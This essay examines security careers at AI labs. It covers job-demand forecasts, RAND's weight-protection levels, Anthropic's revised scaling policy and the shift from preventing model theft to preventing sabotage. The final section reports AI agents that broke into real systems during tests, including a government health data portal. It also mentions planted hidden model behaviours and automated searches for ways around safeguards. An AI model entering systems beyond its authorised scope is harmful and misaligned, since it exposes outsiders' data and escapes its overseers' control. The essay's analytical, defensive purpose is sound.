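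An employer's mission isn't enough to make a security job useful, because many employers have security staff mainly to satisfy regulators and customers. Bloomfield warned that this often leads to "security theatre", and that it isn't unusual for professionals to realise they are making very little difference. In an interview, applicants can ask which attackers the organisation is trying to stop, whether it worries about harm to outsiders as well as to itself, and when the security team last changed how people work. If the answers are mostly about certificates and insurance, the employer probably wants security staff for compliance.

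### From welcoming beginners to wanting veterans

80,000 Hours rated the career more highly soon after Bloomfield's review. Its April 2023 article *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* reported that key organisations, particularly AI labs, often described security roles as very important but hard to fill. Many wanted people who cared about reducing catastrophic risks. Entering the field also had limited personal downsides, because someone who never found a high-impact job would still have valuable skills. At the time, the path required only "some technical knack" and a willingness to do the work.

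The 2026 review, 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, recommends the path to people who already have security experience or can build it quickly. It argues that most people can learn what they need to know about AI far more easily than they can learn security, and that the problems are too urgent for AI specialists to spend years retraining. The advice changed partly because the new review covers only work that could help prevent an AI catastrophe, whereas Bloomfield also covered charities, biology labs and governments.

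80,000 Hours now considers the shortages most severe in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. Infrastructure security protects the networks and data centres that hold model weights. Verification means checking that companies and governments keep to agreements about AI, for example by confirming what a training run is for. Hardware specialists might design chips that can prove their location, or packaging that reveals tampering. People who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of machine learning are rare and also in great demand. Chaver similarly found the greatest need for mid-career security engineers from AI labs, large cloud companies and national security. Chaver estimated that only about 120 people had significantly advanced the work of securing AI infrastructure against existential risks, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time.

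A beginner who followed the 2023 route, with a degree and then a few years in a good security team, would be ready in about 2033. For people who don't want to wait that long, 80,000 Hours now suggests joining a research fellowship such as MATS or Astra, working in a leading academic group, or quickly becoming an expert in one narrow subject, such as a particular way of verifying hardware. Specialising this early conflicts with Bloomfield's advice to learn a broad range of skills first. Broad skills are more useful to someone who is the only security specialist at a small charity, while a narrow specialist fits better in a research team with senior people to direct the work. But many AI security organisations are small and offer little supervision, which is hard on anyone still learning. Beginners who can't find a strong mentor in AI should probably still train elsewhere, and expect that they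 will likely end up in a conventional security career.

Someone with ten years in security can apply immediately. Most roles require little or no knowledge of AI at first, and even non-profits may match ordinary security salaries. Experience defending cloud systems or hardware against government hackers is more relevant than ten years of preparing for audits, and management experience is valuable because the field has far more junior people than senior ones. The harder adjustment may be working without colleagues who know enough about security to spot mistakes.

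## How security work at AI labs has turned out

In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser also guessed how many jobs there would be for people who took their advice. They thought organisations working on global catastrophic risks could already use roughly 3 to 15 people with serious security expertise, mostly in AI. They thought demand would more likely than not pass 25 people within ten years, by June 2029. They called more than 75 "plausible" if the leading AI projects grew and cyberattacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

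### Counting the jobs

Counting every security job at an AI lab would make the forecast trivially true, because any large company employs people to protect its payroll and laptops. A fairer rule is to count a job only if it needs substantial security experience and exists mainly to prevent a catastrophe, for example by stopping a government from stealing a dangerous model.

The rule is hard to apply from outside. In 2026 the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* listed security posts at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Sequent, which does alignment research. It also listed a job at an organisation called Security Level 5, described as helping to protect AI data centres against hostile states. That job clearly qualifies, as does Sequent's, which involves protecting model weights and confining AI agents. But a "detection and response" analyst at xAI might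 deal mostly with foreign intelligence services or mostly with phishing emails.

The best available count, by Chaver, is about 120 people, or 40 to 60 full-time equivalents. It leaves out larger fields such as testing models for misuse and protecting power grids. Chaver estimated that 30 to 40 people work on preventing the theft of models and algorithms, 30 to 50 on preventing tampering, 20 to 30 on verifying what computers are being used for, and at most 30 on everything else.

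Chaver listed organisations and estimated how many people at each worked on relevant projects, so the total may count some people twice. Dan Lahav, for example, runs the security company Irregular and, according to its *Securing AI Model Weights*, co-wrote a report for the research organisation RAND. The total also includes policy researchers, some of whom may not be security experts.

The first forecast has therefore come true early. Even the low end of the full-time estimate is well above 25, and demand must be higher still because it includes vacancies. Whether demand has passed 75 depends on whether one counts people or full-time posts, so I'd call that forecast unresolved. Because "plausible" has no number attached, almost any outcome would have been consistent with it.

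Passing 25 full-time jobs was a modest target for an industry that has grown as fast as AI. A few dozen is still a very small market for anyone deciding whether to spend five years training.

### How well the labs are protected

These people have produced a common scale for measuring security. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees. The experts judged how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level on the scale where attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks. Each level also includes the defences of the levels below it.

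| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
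| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Steps towards cutting systems off from outside networks |

The limit on outgoing data works because the weights of a leading model are large. If they take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second, copying them out takes about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The same limit does little to protect a clever training method, which may fit in a few lines of code.

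Chaver reports that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all refer to RAND's work. Chaver also credits researchers with an idea for checking where AI chips are. The Trump administration's AI plan later mentioned this idea, and Nvidia developed it into a feature. These are real achievements for such a small field, though labs still have to act on RAND's common scale for it to protect anything.

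Labs keep the details of their defences secret, so outsiders have to guess how secure they are. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most leading labs were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and others far behind. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading labs at roughly SL3. The labs' own statements are hard to check. xAI said its security could stop a motivated attacker who lacks government backing from stealing critical information about its models, a claim that *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* calls "very implausible".

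Even on the generous estimate, the labs aren't ready for the government hackers who were the main worry in 2019.

AI labs have also made more basic mistakes. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and initially released it only to selected users. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised people reportedly gained access on launch day through access meant for a contractor. The month before, a badly configured website system had revealed information about the model early, and Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Since these failures did not require a foreign intelligence service, ordinary security work at an AI lab, such as carefully managing contractors' accounts, can help prevent unauthorised people from using a dangerous model.

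SL5 is much further off. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who in 2025 wanted American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in 2026. Thiergart thinks the methods governments use to keep secrets would not transfer easily to AI labs. Many of the labs' best engineers are not US citizens, security clearances take too long, and few engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. It is also unclear whether a lab could keep serving customers at SL5.

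### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Karnofsky, who works on the policy, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that it had helped Anthropic's security team. He recalled Anthropic saying publicly that the team had told the company it couldn't comply with the policy without more staff, and got them, though he gave no numbers. His account is useful to anyone choosing an employer because it suggests that a written requirement can help a security team get resources that general concern about risk might not.

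He also thought some of the industry's commitments on protecting weights were unreasonable. One worry behind them was that a lone terrorist might steal a model to help make a bioweapon. Karnofsky pointed out that this person would have to steal the weights, retrain the model and then run it, and that anyone with the resources to do this probably has an easier way to make one. He thought commitments work best when they are tough but achievable. A company that can't meet a commitment has in effect promised to stop, and he saw little benefit in one company stopping while its rivals carried on.

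In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy along those lines. Anthropic (2026) explained that a company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone, and quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security roughly at SL4 is now a recommendation for the industry, covering models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons and models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

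Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But delay would hurt Anthropic least in that situation.

In November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. It recommends that the industry have security around SL4 at that threshold. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had placed the labs one level lower that spring.

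Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic now had "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. Anthropic replaced the old requirements with a public list of goals, which it can change, though outsiders can at least see what happens to them. One project was to build a small-scale version of how the company would work under extreme security. Anthropic postponed the project's first phase from May to September 2026 so that staff could focus on fixing many smaller weaknesses, a broader effort due by July 2027. It then reported that it had tested isolated computing environments but done little on physical security.

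Fixing small weaknesses first was probably the right decision after the lapses that spring. But the new policy weakens a security chief's argument for more staff. A chief who falls behind can now say that the company will be embarrassed, but no longer that the next model has to wait.

### From theft to sabotage

In the same 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky questioned his earlier emphasis on preventing the theft of model weights, which is a matter of confidentiality (keeping secret information from attackers). He had begun to think labs should focus more on integrity, which means keeping attackers from altering or sabotaging a system. For example, an attacker might train a model to secretly serve someone else. RAND deliberately left integrity out of its 2024 report, which acknowledges Karnofsky's help.

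He asked listeners to imagine ten companies with equally good models. If three of them become impossible to rob, a government can steal a model from one of the other seven. But if attackers sabotage seven, the world still has three sources of AI it can trust.

In a hypothetical example, attackers have a 50% chance of breaking into each of ten labs, independently of the others. The chance that they steal at least one model is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Making three labs perfectly secure reduces it only to 1 − 0.5⁷, or 99.2%. Securing nine labs leaves a 50% chance, so about half the total benefit comes from securing the last one.

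If the attackers instead want to sabotage the models, five of the ten labs should escape on average when none is perfectly secure. Securing three raises that to 6.5, because those three are safe and half of the other seven should escape too. Each additional secure lab raises the average by 0.5, whatever the other labs do.

Protecting a few labs against sabotage still helps if break-ins aren't independent. Suppose all ten labs use the same vulnerable software, so that attackers get into either all of them or none. Securing three labs still raises the average number of unsabotaged labs from 5 to 6.5. It also cuts the chance of losing every trustworthy model from 50% to zero, which makes it even more valuable than when break-ins are independent. But it doesn't reduce the chance that some model gets stolen.

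It matters more whether customers can tell which labs are safe. If they can't, having 6.5 clean models out of ten is much less reassuring. Karnofsky argued that a company able to prove its model was clean could win customers from those that couldn't. Anthropic has made a start on this with a prototype that checks whether outputs really come from a particular set of weights, according to its *Previous goals*. A related system for signing internal traffic has caught one rare, harmless fault. This kind of check should help if an intruder swaps the model after training. It wouldn't reveal a hidden behaviour planted during training, because the system would have been told to expect the altered weights.

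The argument is weakest if one lab is far ahead. Thieves would then want that lab's model most, because the nine worse models would be a poor substitute. Securing it would reduce the chance of losing the best model from 50% to zero.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that at the end of 2026 the best model anyone could download was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Stealing one of those closed models would therefore give a thief roughly a three-month advantage over someone who downloaded a free one, which supports Karnofsky's change of emphasis. But labs also have stronger unreleased models, some without the usual safeguards, and stealing one of those could be worth much more. If AI is speeding up its own development, a three-month advantage is also worth more than it used to be.

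Thiergart reaches a similar conclusion by considering rivalry between countries. If the United States and China are evenly matched when AI begins to automate AI research, each has a strong reason to sabotage the other, and the victim may never catch up.

Rob Wiblin raised an objection from researchers who think some vulnerability might be useful, because two competing countries may not dare to race ahead if both fear that their models are compromised. Karnofsky thought they might just as easily take the risk, each expecting the other to do the same. I find his reply more persuasive, since governments have often relied on military technology they didn't fully trust when the alternative was falling behind.

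The change of emphasis needn't mean starting again for someone already in security. Karnofsky thought many of the protections overlap. The main difference is that integrity work requires understanding how a model is trained, because an attacker would interfere with the training.

### When the models became the intruders

Most of this work was about protecting AI from people until 2026, when Mythos Preview drew attention to the problem of protecting people from AI. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may rival some of the best-resourced attackers at hacking. The time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it had fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

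*The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disputes that AI hacking ability jumped suddenly. It notes that scores on a well-known programming test had risen roughly as forecasters expected. The test measures hacking ability only indirectly, but if the trend was predictable, the labs had less excuse for being unprepared.

Later, the labs' own agents gained access to outside systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that the systems were real, and found no attempt to conceal their actions. In one of OpenAI's cases, an agent entered an Australian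 government health data portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

A properly isolated test system would have contained the Anthropic models however they behaved, though better-behaved models would have stopped anyway. Isolating systems is a traditional security skill, and few people had been applying it to AI. Chaver estimated that the two areas closest to the problem, safely using AI workers that nobody fully trusts and handling models that escape control, had between 6 and 20 contributors altogether. If labs have since hired more people for this work, that would be one of the best reasons to enter the field now.

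AI is also taking over some security tasks. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It had also paid outsiders to look for the same weaknesses. In 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once, and it took a day or two instead of weeks or months. The company also wants AI to be investigating some cyberattacks with little or no human involvement by January 2027.

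This is bad news for people who hoped to start by reviewing alerts or hunting for routine flaws. It is less of a threat to those who decide which systems an agent may reach, or who work out whether the AI reviewing the logs can be trusted. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of its data centres, because it was building more of them. Several labs were still advertising security jobs that year, so AI does not seem to have removed the need for security staff, though the adverts can't show how many junior posts the labs have decided not to create.
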